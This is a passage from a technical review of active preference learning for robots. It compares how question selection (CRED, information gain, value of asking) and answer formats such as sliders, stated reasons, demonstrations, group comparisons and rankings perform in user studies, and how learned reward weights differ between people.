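*CRED* gets more information from each answer by constructing its questions in two stages. It draws several very different candidate weights from the posterior, finds the best trajectory for each, and keeps the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. It also searches for surroundings in which such a pair would be most informative, for instance by turning a grass path into gravel or moving the objects on the table. A rival method limited to questions about its current surroundings levelled off at about 60 per cent accuracy and had no informative questions left after roughly eight.

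Tests with simulated people make these methods look better than they are, partly because a simulated person's true weights apply to exactly the features that the robot measures. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the *CRED* work, Tung, Hayes and Roncone explicitly assume that the robot knows the features and that the true rewards carry over to new environments. A real passenger may care about something that the designer left out, such as how hard the car brakes, and then no number of answers will recover the right weights.

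Simulated people also answer according to the choice model that the robot uses to interpret them, or make no errors. It is seldom clear in advance how consistent a real person will be. In the earlier example, if the robot assumes a β of 2 but the person's β is 0.5, a question expected to yield 0.28 bit yields only about 0.025 bit. At that rate, four features would require nearly 300 answers instead of 26.

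Finally, a simulated person can read any pair of trajectories equally well, which can make simulated results misleading. *CRED* tested its method against several rivals, one of which picked the most informative pair from a pool of random trajectories in random surroundings. In the simulated delivery task, this rival kept up with *CRED*, partly because its trajectories did not have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features. Real people found these wandering routes hard to interpret, and the rival did clearly worse than *CRED* when it learned from their answers.

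In one respect, though, the simulations make the task too hard. They usually draw the true weights from every possible direction, including weights that favour near misses. Real people agree about most such things, so a robot that starts from sensible expectations has less to learn.

### Studies with assigned preferences

*CRED*'s user study had 25 participants from a university campus, who answered six questions per task under each of three methods. The researchers told participants to keep the robot arm from passing over electronics in the tabletop task. In the delivery task, they told participants to avoid asphalt roads and that routes over grass might use more energy. The researchers translated these instructions into weights, which they compared with the weights learned from participants' answers.

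They measured reward correlation by computing the reward of many combinations of feature values under both sets of weights and correlating the results. This measure behaves much like the alignment score, except that features with a wider range count for more. The table gives the median for each method.

| Method | Tabletop | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Most informative pair from random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
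| Variations on the best trajectory for the current average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of *CRED*'s advantages were statistically significant except the one over the second method in the tabletop task. Participants also found its questions easier to answer (a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other two methods) and reported less mental workload.

The score of 0.97 after six answers is consistent with the counting argument because every participant had the same target, and a method can do very well on one target without doing well on most others. Six answers can separate at most 64 estimates. If people's weights pointed in all directions equally often, those estimates could reach an alignment score of 0.95 for at most 43 per cent of people with the four tabletop features and at most 12 per cent with the five delivery features.

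This target was also fairly easy to get close to. The true tabletop weights were −2 for electronics, −1 for trajectory length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. An estimate that counted only electronics would have an alignment score of 0.89. In the delivery task, an estimate that counted only asphalt would score 0.91. So the study is good evidence that six well-chosen answers can reveal what matters most to a person, but weaker evidence that they can reveal how that person balances several things.

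The lower scores in the delivery task may partly reflect the instructions. The researchers' weights made asphalt two and a half times as bad as grass, but participants heard only that they should avoid asphalt and that grass might cost energy. Someone who followed the instructions could still have answered as though grass were harmless. A simpler reason may be that participants gave only six answers, while the task needed about 16 in simulation.

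Merker and colleagues asked 10 questions per task, but their robot started from demonstrations that neglected one feature, the distance to either the laptop or the person. The study compared four versions of the method, with or without the corrected prior and with or without an explanation of which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers had made six predictions.

| Prediction | Result with 12 participants |
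|---|---|
| The corrected prior leads to better learned rewards | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations lead to better learned rewards | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make the questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of the questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
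| People prefer the versions with explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

Together, the prior and the explanations also improved the result by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations reduced the reported workload, but the prior did not affect it. This is unsurprising, because people see the explanations but not the prior.

The last row is based on only 12 rankings. The two versions with explanations ranked better on average (2.1 and 2.2, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for the other two), but a difference this size could easily arise by chance. One participant said that a hint about the robot's uncertainty made teaching easier, while another did not know how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

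Counting helps to explain why 10 answers helped so much here. If the robot already knows how the other features compare with one another, it only has to learn the neglected feature's weight relative to them. The possible directions then lie along a half-circle instead of filling a four-dimensional space. Five estimates, each good for 36 degrees, cover the half-circle. Picking the right one takes three error-free answers, or about eight at 0.28 bit each. The simulations are consistent with this, since most of the benefit came early. The largest gap between the corrected and uncorrected priors, 30.8 per cent, appeared after four answers, in a kitchen task where the demonstrations had neglected two features.

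### Studies with people's own preferences

In the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues, which used the simulated car's five features, each participant gave 10 answers about their own preferences. By the counting argument, even people who never err would have to give at least 10 answers, and at 0.28 bit per answer the robot would have needed about 32. The 10 answers therefore cannot have identified most participants' weights from scratch, and the researchers used them only to adjust the reference distribution that the car started from.

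Participants preferred the driving from their learned weights to driving from slightly or greatly altered weights. The slight alteration tested whether the learned weights were a local optimum, where any small change would make the driving worse.

This result shows that people liked the final driving behaviour, but it doesn't show how much their answers contributed to it. To measure that, participants would also have had to rate driving based on the reference distribution alone. If the reference was already close to what most people want, they might have rated it just as highly without answering any questions. This is plausible because most participants ended up with very similar weights.

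Studies that began without such a reference generally used more answers. Participants in Bıyık and colleagues' comparison of information gain and volume removal gave 15 answers per method. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used 20 answers in a driving study that also included questions about individual features. Bıyık and Sadigh collected 150 answers from each person, and the behaviour looked right after about 70 for the simulated car and about 100 for the ball-tossing machine. Answers take even more effort to collect in trials with walking exoskeletons, because the wearer has to walk in each gait before comparing it with another.

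### Asking only when the answer matters

All these studies collect their answers before the robot starts work. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a simulated car instead asked its questions while driving, and only when the answer was likely to improve what it did next. Each question compared two immediate actions, such as slowing down and moving one lane to the right, rather than two whole trajectories.

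The car prepares by training on many different sets of preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. For each set, it learns a function Q, which gives the total reward it can expect if it takes a certain action now and drives well afterwards. On the road, it keeps a posterior over the sets of preferences and repeatedly computes the value of asking:

value of asking = E over answers[ max over actions of E(Q given the answer) ] − max over actions of E(Q)

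The first term is the expected reward of the best action after hearing the answer. The second is the expected reward of the best action without asking. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the car asks the most valuable question. (The formula printed in the paper finds the best action separately for each set of preferences before averaging. Taken literally, this would give every question a value of zero, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

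Suppose the car comes up behind the lorry and assigns equal probability to its passenger being the commuter or her father. The quick pass would give the commuter 2.6 and her father 1.4, an average of 2.0. The wide pass would give them 1.8 and 3.0, an average of 2.4, so without asking, the car should make the wide pass. If the passenger answered without error, the car could always choose the right pass, for an average of 2.8, so asking would raise the average by 0.4. With β = 1 the answer is less reliable, and asking raises the average by about 0.14. On the wider road, where the car can keep a larger gap without slowing down, both passengers want the larger gap, so asking gains nothing, whatever probabilities the car assigns to the two passengers.

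Myers and colleagues tested this with 22 people. Each stated a preferred lane, a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and which of the two mattered more. They then answered questions during five simulated drives with each of three methods. In one rival method, the questions came at random moments. In the other, they came when the car's estimate of its best action's value was uncertain.

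| Method | Average number of questions | Difference from preferred speed | "The car drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the answer is valuable | 8.2 | 7.9% | 5.4 |
| Asks when unsure | 10.3 | 14.7% | 4.7 |
| Asks at random moments | 8.8 | 11.3% | 4.3 |

The new method asked each person between 8 and 41 questions. The range is wide because the published counts could refer to a single drive or to all five. The method that asked when unsure wasted most of its questions, repeating the previous one 8.5 times on average, which the new method never did. Participants rated the new method above random timing on all five survey questions. The only statistically significant difference in ratings between the new method and the one that asked when unsure was that participants thought the new method asked at more important moments.

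For people who cared more about their lane, the car spent 56 per cent of the time in their preferred lane, compared with 51 and 47 per cent with the other methods. The standard errors were 5 to 10 percentage points, so the evidence on lanes is weak.

This study could check the learned preferences against those participants had stated, which is rarely possible. But typing a preferred speed into a form, as participants had already done, takes less effort than answering eight comparisons while driving. Comparisons are more useful for preferences that people can't easily put into numbers, such as how much speed they would give up to stay in their lane. Drivers also have to answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic.

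### Do chosen questions beat random ones when people answer?

In simulation, a robot that chooses its questions usually needs fewer answers than one that asks at random. The evidence from real people is limited. Bıyık and colleagues did not include random questions in their user study, and both methods compared with *CRED* chose their questions by some rule. Myers and colleagues tested a method that asked at random times, but it always asked about the two actions that looked best.

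In the most direct test, Zhou and Biyik compared five methods for neural reward models. When a program answered the questions, choosing them by information gain worked at least as well as choosing them at random for all five methods. When a crowd of human annotators answered, none of the five did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

One likely reason is that a crowd doesn't have a single set of weights. Suppose half the annotators are like the commuter and half are like her father. With β = 1, about 43 per cent will choose the quick pass, however many answers the robot collects, even though no single annotator is that undecided. Active selection makes this worse because it picks questions for which the candidate weights predict different answers, and annotators in a mixed crowd often disagree on those questions. Random selection includes more questions that everyone answers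 the same way, and a single model can learn from those.

The difficulty of the questions may also matter. Choosing questions by information gain avoids the hard ones that Bıyık and colleagues warned about only if the choice model correctly predicts which questions are hard. A neural network trained on a few dozen answers may predict this poorly, for example by assigning very different rewards to two movements that look almost the same to a person.

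A third possible explanation lies in the test rather than the people. If researchers take their human answers from an existing collection, an active method can only choose among pairs that somebody has already labelled. It cannot construct its own questions, and *CRED* gained much of its advantage by doing so.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. If disagreement within the crowd is the main one, the result is weak evidence about a robot that learns from one owner, but if the questions were too hard, such a robot would have the same problem.

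### What "a few" has meant

The table covers the studies in which people answered a short series of questions.

| Study and task | Features | Answers per person | Preference | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh, simulated car | 5 | 10, added to a reference distribution | Own | Rating of the driving | Learned weights preferred to altered ones |
| Bıyık and colleagues, simulated car and ball-tosser | Short hand-chosen list | 15 per method | Own | Choice between two final trajectories | Information gain preferred to volume removal |
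| Myers and colleagues, simulated driving | Lane, speed, acceleration, following distance | 8 to 41, after training on many preferences | Own, stated in advance | Difference from preferred speed | 7.9%, compared with 11.3% for random timing |
| *CRED*, tabletop | 4 | 6 | Assigned | Reward correlation | Median 0.97 |
| *CRED*, delivery | 5 | 6 | Assigned | Reward correlation | Median 0.78 |
| Merker and colleagues, carrying coffee | 4, one of them neglected | 10, added to demonstrations | Assigned | True reward of the top-ranked trajectories | Better with the corrected prior and with explanations |

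In studies with people, "a few" has usually meant 6 to 15 answers per task. Only the two *CRED* rows report whether the robot recovered the weights, and everyone in that study had the same target. The other rows report behaviour, and three of the four robots in them started with a reference distribution, demonstrations or earlier training. When people stated their own preferences and the robot started with none of these, it took about 70 to 100 answers for the behaviour to look right.

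## Can other kinds of answer reveal more per question?

A question with n possible answers gives a robot at most log₂ n bits of information, so a two-way comparison never gives more than one. Researchers have tried to get more from each question by asking people for a reason, a strength of preference, a ranking, a demonstration or a written instruction. The smallest addition, the "about equal" answer described earlier, raises the limit to 1.6 bits. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give it this likelihood:

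P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

When δ, the smallest difference that the person notices, is zero, the formula turns back into the ordinary choice model.

Every richer answer needs a likelihood like this one. The likelihood is also an assumption about people, and it can be wrong.

### Which feature decided the choice?

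*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* follows each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? The driving task had seven features, so a choice and a reason together have 14 possible answers and a limit of 3.8 bits. The robot gives this probability to the answer "feature f":

P(f) = exp(β_f w_f |Δφ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β_f wᵢ |Δφᵢ|)

Δφ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in feature f, and β_f is the rationality coefficient for this kind of question. The formula assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference.

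A person's reason for a choice can be informative even when the choice itself is almost certain. In the earlier example, one pass was one unit faster and had one unit more clearance, so the choice yielded only 0.01 bit. Asking which advantage mattered more yields 0.28 bit if β_f is 2. But if the passenger has to give up clearance for speed, and these are the only two features, anyone who picks the faster pass must have done so for its speed. Asking for the reason is then like asking the first question again.

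The formula drops the sign of the feature difference but keeps the sign of the weight. If someone dislikes driving near the edge of the road, the weight on that feature is negative, so the formula gives a very low probability that they will name it, even when that feature decided their choice. The researchers used a version without this problem when they estimated β_f from people's answers.

#### Did giving reasons make people more accurate?

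In a pilot with a few people, the researchers estimated β for the comparison answers at 1.6 when they asked for comparisons alone and 5.65 when they also asked for reasons. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, the model predicts that people pick the better one 69 per cent of the time at a β of 1.6 and 94 per cent at 5.65. Most participants also thought the extra question helped them compare.

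However, the two estimates come from different questions. When the robot was going to ask for a reason, it chose pairs with small overall differences that involved only a few features, and the researchers acknowledge that such pairs may be easier to compare. The small differences could also inflate the estimate directly. If people are equally consistent on two sets of questions, but the reward differences in one set are 3.5 times smaller, the estimated β for that set would be 3.5 times larger, which alone would turn 1.6 into 5.6. A fair test would show people the same pairs with and without the extra question.

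The simulations give better evidence that reasons help. In one, the simulated people made no mistakes in their comparisons, and the researchers varied only how reliably these people named the right feature. The robot learned faster when the reasons were accurate, and when they were random it learned about as well as it would have from comparisons alone.

Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type about their own preferences. In ten new traffic scenes, they compared driving optimised for the weights from each method, and chose the driving learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time. This is evidence that asking for reasons produces better driving from the same number of questions, though answering each one with a reason required more of the person. Both kinds of question were selected by volume removal, and comparisons without reasons might have performed better if selected by information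 gain.

### How much better is it?

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider that runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). Without errors, the person would set it to

slider = (R(A) − R(B)) / (α × D)

where D is the largest reward difference between any two available trajectories. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how freely the person uses the ends of the slider, and any result beyond −1 or 1 counts as the end point. Suppose D is 2 for the commuter, who scores the quick pass 0.8 higher than the wide one. With α = 1 she sets the slider to 0.4, and with α = 0.5 she sets it to 0.8. The robot has to estimate α along with her weights, or it will mistake a bold slider user for someone with strong preferences.

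The full model adds Gaussian noise and rounds to the nearest tenth, which leaves 21 slider positions. Each answer can therefore carry at most 4.4 bits, but people do not use a slider that precisely. In a pilot with three people, a noise level of 0.35 fitted best, more than a sixth of the slider's length. If people's intended positions are spread evenly along the slider, this much noise leaves less than one bit per answer. The same calculation gives about 0.7 bit for a question with three answers (A, B or about equal), so the slider should help much less than its 21 positions suggest.

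In simulated driving with ten features and much less noise, the slider improved the learned weights more than the driving. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the alignment score was 0.77 with three-way choices and 0.86 with the slider (a table in the paper gives 0.79 and 0.90). But the driving learned from three-way choices already achieved 97 per cent of the best possible reward, so the slider could add at most 3 per cent. With questions chosen by maximum regret, slider answers led to the best possible driving even though the alignment score was only about 0.75.

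Two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, found a similar pattern. Participants watched videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink and answered ten questions per method according to their own preferences.

| Measure | Three-way choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten held-out answers, random questions | −51.2 | −36.2 |
| Log-likelihood of ten held-out answers, information gain | −46.0 | −28.8 |
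| Rating of the final trajectory (out of 5), random questions | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Rating of the final trajectory (out of 5), information gain | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering (out of 5), first and second study | 4.5 and 4.6 | 3.8 and 3.6 |

The slider clearly improved prediction, but people clearly found it harder to use. They also did not feel that it let them express more. The differences in how they rated the final trajectory could easily be due to chance. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory among the 120 available.

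The held-out answers were slider positions, which might favour a model trained on sliders, but that model's advantage remained when the researchers tested on a mixture of slider positions and choices. A bigger concern is that the predictions were weak. If the scores use natural logarithms, a model that gave all 21 positions equal probability would score −30.4, about as well as the best slider model and much better than the models trained on choices. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the high noise level may mean their model of slider use is inaccurate.

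### Demonstrating first, then comparing

In Palan and colleagues' method, called DemPref, the person first controls the robot through the task, and the robot treats the result as evidence about w:

P(demonstration given w) ∝ exp(β_D w·φ(demonstration))

The robot uses the resulting posterior as its prior for the comparisons. β_D is small because people find robots hard to control. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues mostly set it to 0.02, and use β = 1 in their choice model for comparisons.

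The method also simplifies the update by leaving out the trajectories that the person could have shown but didn't. If the commuter demonstrates a pass with speed 0.8 and gap 0.2, the formula favours weights that count speed four times as much as gap. It does so even if traffic made every slower pass impossible, in which case her speed was not evidence of what she wanted.

Even so, one demonstration saved many questions in simulation. With it, the robot needed 10 comparisons to reach an alignment score that otherwise took 30 for a car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a Fetch arm. On the Fetch arm, three demonstrations did worse than one. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for that robot, and several poor ones made it more confident in the wrong weights.

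Bıyık, Losey and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but if it comes first, the robot can ask about whatever it left unclear. Their proof is sound for a single question, but for a longer series they assume that picking the best next question each time gives the best series, which need not be true. In simulation, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

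In the user study, 15 people taught a real Fetch arm a preference the researchers had assigned, which was to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Participants thought the robot did the task better after one demonstration and 15 comparisons than after five demonstrations, and they preferred teaching it with the combination. They did not find the combination easier, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

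The robot trained only on demonstrations sometimes did not try to reach the goal because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test layouts. The study therefore shows that comparisons can correct errors a robot learns from demonstrations. No group in the study gave only comparisons, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes only from simulation.

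### Comparing groups of trajectories

A single trajectory can be a poor example of what a set of weights produces. A robot whose weights favour caution may still bump into a chair in one room. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows people two groups of trajectories, each group generated with its own weights, and asks which group is better.

The choice model applies to each pair of trajectories, one from each group. The robot assumes that a person prefers a group if they prefer its trajectory in clearly more than half of the pairs, for example two-thirds. It then discards the region of weights that the rejected group represents and searches the rest for the most likely weights. The answer still carries at most one bit, but it should be more reliable. Hwang and colleagues show that, under favourable assumptions, groups of five keep the chance of discarding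 the correct region below 5 per cent.

They tested this with a simulated robot that searches houses for objects. Its reward had five features, including speed, safety and how thoroughly it explored. People answered on behalf of someone in a given scenario, such as a parent with a sleeping child, so the preferences were again assigned. Other participants judged whether the resulting behaviour suited its scenario better than behaviour learned for a different one. Guessing would favour the matching behaviour half the time, a win rate of 0.5.

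| What the person provides | Number | Cosine with experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of single trajectories | 50 | 0.36 | 0.552 |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 0.650 |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 0.588 |
| One demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 0.556 |
| One written instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 0.600 |

The published gain of 17.8 per cent is the relative increase from 0.552 to 0.650. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because people saw 100 trajectories in total with each of the three comparison methods.

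The result for single trajectories is suspiciously bad, though. If the experts gave one feature a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, as in several sample answers in the paper, then weighting all five features equally would give a cosine of 0.71 with theirs. Fifty comparisons did much worse. The method may have put all the weight on one feature, because the paper's measure of inequality between the weights was 0.8, the value a Gini index gives when the other four features have none. The method used only the single most likely set of weights. Averaging over a posterior, as most of the earlier studies did, would have kept some weight on the other features. Part of the gain may therefore come from a weak baseline rather than from the groups.

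#### Saying it in words

For the last row of the table, Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the task, definitions of the features, and an instruction, such as to find something quietly at midnight, and it replied with five weights. It did best when the researchers had it reason step by step, with a cosine of 0.61. Also adding worked examples from experts lowered the cosine to 0.48.

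The weights derived from one sentence scored worse on the cosine measure than equal weights probably would have, yet they produced behaviour that suited the scenario better than the behaviour learned from 50 comparisons. As in the lorry example, good behaviour did not require accurate weights. The sentence also took the person almost no effort. But the language model returned a single set of weights without a likelihood, so the robot has no way to judge how far to trust them or which question to ask next. One remedy would be to centre a prior on the suggested weights and update it with comparisons.

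### Rankings and the experience of teaching

A person who ranks three trajectories gives one of six possible answers, which can carry up to 2.6 bits of information. The usual likelihood treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. Suppose the commuter scores three passes at 2.6, 1.8 and 1.0. With β = 1, she puts the best one first with probability 0.61 and then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.69, so she gives the right ranking with probability 0.42.

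Palan and colleagues found in simulation that ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. This fits the limits, since picking one of five gives at most 2.3 bits. Ranking also saves viewing time. A robot that asked about each pair among three trajectories separately would have to show six clips instead of three. The person still has to make two or three comparisons in their head, however, so the thinking takes about as long. (Rankings can also help to separate groups of people who want different things.)

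Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, studied what it is like to teach a robot this way. Choosing questions by information gain favours options that the robot currently scores equally but that differ as much as possible. Such options usually vary most midway between the best and the worst behaviour. The robot therefore keeps showing mediocre trajectories even when it has nearly learned the person's preferences, and the person sees no progress.

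Another method, CMA-ES, searches directly for behaviour that the person likes. It draws trajectories at random around a central one, has the person rank them, and moves the centre towards the ones they ranked highly. The trajectories improve from round to round, but they often look too similar to rank. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many trajectories around the same centre, clusters them, and shows the person the middle of each cluster, so the trajectories improve and still look different.

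In simulations with four features, information gain recovered the weights best, with an average alignment score of 0.93 over the session, compared with 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG scored higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.37 for information gain. It was also faster at that size, taking about 5 milliseconds to generate a question, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand them objects, and taught a small social robot to express emotions through gestures. They ranked three trajectories at a time and rated each method afterwards.

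| Method | The robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Average rank (0 worst, 2 best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People found the information-gain questions about as easy to rank as those from CMA-ES-IG, but they liked the information-gain method least overall. They could press a button at any time to see the robot's current best guess, but this did not make up for the questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues mention similar earlier research, in which easy questions chosen by information gain could leave people thinking that the robot had not understood them. A method that learns quickly may therefore still frustrate the person teaching it. The study didn't measure whether the robots learned people's preferences more accurately, and because everyone gave rankings, it didn't test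 whether rankings work better than comparisons.

### Is a richer answer always worth having?

The table lists what each format offers and requires. The last column shows whether a study with people has tested the format against comparisons alone.

| Answer | Limit (bits) | What the person does | Main assumption | Tested against comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and reason, 7 features | 3.8 | Watches two trajectories, picks one, names a feature | People know which feature decided their choice | Yes |
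| Slider, 21 positions | 4.4 | Watches two, judges the strength of the preference | The slider moves in proportion to reward | Yes, with "about equal" allowed |
| Demonstration, then comparisons | No fixed limit | Controls the robot, then compares | People demonstrate roughly what they want | No |
| Choice between groups of two | 1 | Watches four, picks a group | The trajectories show what each set of weights does | Yes |
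| Ranking of three | 2.6 | Watches three, puts them in order | People rank by making one choice after another | No |
| Written instruction | No fixed limit | Writes a sentence | The language model turns words into the right weights | Yes |

The limits do not reliably predict the results. The slider has the highest fixed limit but did not clearly improve the robot's behaviour, while the group comparison has the lowest and raised the win rate. More reliable answers can help more than more detailed ones. The assumption behind demonstrations also fails in a known case, since people may want a car to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves.

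Most of these studies gave each method the same number of questions, which favours the richer formats. A designer would want to know how much the robot learns per minute of the person's time. Only the group comparisons came close to testing this, by keeping the number of trajectories constant.

#### The "I don't know" result

A simulation in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* shows that a richer answer can also make learning worse. When asked which feature decided their choice, the simulated people answered "I don't know" whenever no feature clearly stood out. In those cases, the robot learned only from the comparison. The table gives the probability that the robot assigned to the true weights after 40 questions.

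| Version | Probability of the true weights |
|---|---|
| People must always name a feature | 0.012 |
| People may answer "I don't know" | 0.016 |
| People may answer "I don't know", and the robot allows for this when choosing questions | 0.003 |

Letting people skip the question helped because it kept out reasons that were close to guesses. But when the robot also predicted who would skip which question, it did about as badly as if it had never asked for reasons, even though its model of the simulated people was exactly right, including the threshold at which they gave up. So an accurate model of how people answer is not enough to make a richer answer useful. A wrong model is not always harmful either, since the robot coped with randomly named features while assuming that they were informative.

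The researchers suspect the cause is volume removal, the rule used to choose the questions. This is plausible because volume removal can favour questions that teach the robot nothing. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because a robot that expects people to skip a question should value that question less and ask a more useful one. The figures also come from a single set of true weights. Repeating the test with information gain and many sets of weights would show whether the selection rule was at fault.

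The robot also ignored part of the answer. Someone who can't say which feature mattered most has revealed that several mattered about equally, which rules out many sets of weights. A robot can learn from this indecision by using the likelihood for "about equal".

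## How much do the learned weights differ between people?

The weights a robot learns from two people's answers to its questions almost never match. Part of the gap may be a real difference in what the two people want. The rest is estimation error, which would appear even if the robot questioned the same person twice. A list of everyone's learned weights is therefore not enough to show that people's preferences differ.

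### Separating real differences from error

Suppose researchers estimate how much each of many people cares about speed. If the errors have nothing to do with the true weights, the two sources of variation add up:

observed variance = true variance + error variance

If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.30 across people and each person's estimate has a standard error of 0.25, squaring these gives an observed variance of 0.09 and an error variance of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0275, is the true variance, so the true standard deviation is about 0.17. In this example, less than a third of the observed variance comes from real differences between people.

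With few participants, even this result is very uncertain. If ten people's estimates have a spread of 0.30, the spread of estimates in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.55 (a 95 per cent interval, if the estimates follow a bell curve). After subtracting the error, the true spread could be anywhere from zero to 0.49.

Researchers can measure the error by estimating each person's weights separately from two halves of their answers and comparing the results. They can also use the width of each person's posterior, but then subtracting the error may be the wrong correction. If the robot uses the posterior mean as its estimate, every estimate is pulled towards the prior, and people look more alike when the robot has learned less about them. If the prior matches the real population, the true variance is the variance of the estimates plus the average posterior variance.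 The same two numbers would then give a true spread of 0.39 instead of 0.17.

The estimates also need a common scale, because the length of w partly reflects how carefully someone answers. Otherwise, if the commuter answered less carefully on a tiring day than on a better one, her preferences would seem to have changed.

### Driving: eight people agree and two do not

In the longest question sessions, ten people each gave 150 answers about a simulated car and another 150 about a ball-tossing machine. They were 18 to 53 years old, and none had used either simulator before. Both tasks had four features. If each answer provides 0.28 bit of information, about 26 answers would be enough for an alignment score of 0.95, so 150 should leave little estimation error for anyone who answers consistently.

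In the driving task, the features were position in the lane, speed, heading and distance to the other car. Biyik and colleagues found that eight people had very similar weights, which agrees with the 2017 driving study. They plot the weights but give no numerical measure of their similarity.

The other two people differed from the rest on avoiding collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second thought some of the collisions were near misses, and accepted them to keep up speed. Bıyık and Sadigh, who first reported the study, suggest that these weights might correspond to a more aggressive driving style.

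There are other explanations. The person who saw near misses may have disagreed with the simulator about whether the cars had touched, rather than with the other participants about how bad a crash is. The person who preferred a collision to leaving the road was ranking two outcomes that no competent car would have to choose between in normal traffic. Such questions were probably common, because the researchers generated the trajectories from random steering and acceleration. The posteriors for these two people also stayed wider than the others after all 150 answers, perhaps because they answered less consistently or because a weighted sum described their preferences badly.

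The agreement among the other eight is also hard to interpret. The researchers had told everyone to aim for safe and efficient driving, so the preference was partly assigned, and the similar weights are weak evidence of what people would choose in their own cars. The final driving also couldn't show much about differences in preferred speed, because Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the speed when they generated driving from the learned weights and let the algorithm choose only the steering.

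### Tossing: the same people want different things

In the tossing task, the same ten people could choose either of two baskets as the target. Three chose the near basket and seven the distant one. Biyik and colleagues sorted the learned weights into four groups:

- people who wanted the distant basket, but thought the near one was better than missing both
- people who wanted the near basket
- people who wanted the distant basket, and preferred a throw that went too far to one that landed in the near basket, because it was at least an attempt at the right target
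- people who resembled the first group but had much less certain weights, because they did not know how to judge a ball that fell between the baskets

The last group differs from the first mainly in how accurately the algorithm had learned its members' weights, so the four groups contain only three clearly different preferences.

A simplified example shows how such preferences appear in the weights. The features measured how far the ball travelled, how high it went, how much it turned, and how far it landed from the closest basket, but none directly identified a basket. In the example, a throw into the distant basket travels 1 unit, a throw into the near basket travels 0.5, and a third throw travels 1.3 and lands 0.3 from the distant basket. The table gives each throw's reward under three sets of weights, ignoring height and turning.

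| Weight on distance travelled | Penalty for landing away from a basket | Distant basket | Near basket | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

A machine that can hit either basket would make the same throw for the people in the top two rows, although they disagree about which miss is worse. The person in the bottom row wants a different throw, but has an alignment score of 0.88 with the person in the top row because both care mainly about hitting a basket. The similarity between two people's weights therefore does not reliably show whether they want the same behaviour.

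The same people did both tasks, so a more varied group of participants cannot explain the greater variety in tossing. The task itself might explain it, but so might the instructions, which gave people a goal for driving but let them choose the target for tossing. A fairer comparison would let people drive however they liked, or have them all aim for the same basket.

### Do one person's preferences change with mood?

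In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues give each person two sets of weights, one for each of two moods, instead of a single fixed set. For example, a driver who has just been cut off may care less about keeping a polite distance. Their model also learns how the traffic shifts the person between moods.

To learn all this, the robot asks its questions in sequence. It first shows a stretch of driving, such as another car cutting in, to put the person in a certain mood. The person then chooses between two continuations, and then between two continuations of the one they chose. Each answer may depend on what the person has just seen, and the model uses this dependence to estimate when their mood changed.

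Bıyık describes a study of this method with ten people and five driving features. Everyone had a large positive weight for speed and a large negative weight for being close to other cars. But the weights for keeping to the centre of the lane and staying away from the edge of the road varied widely between people.

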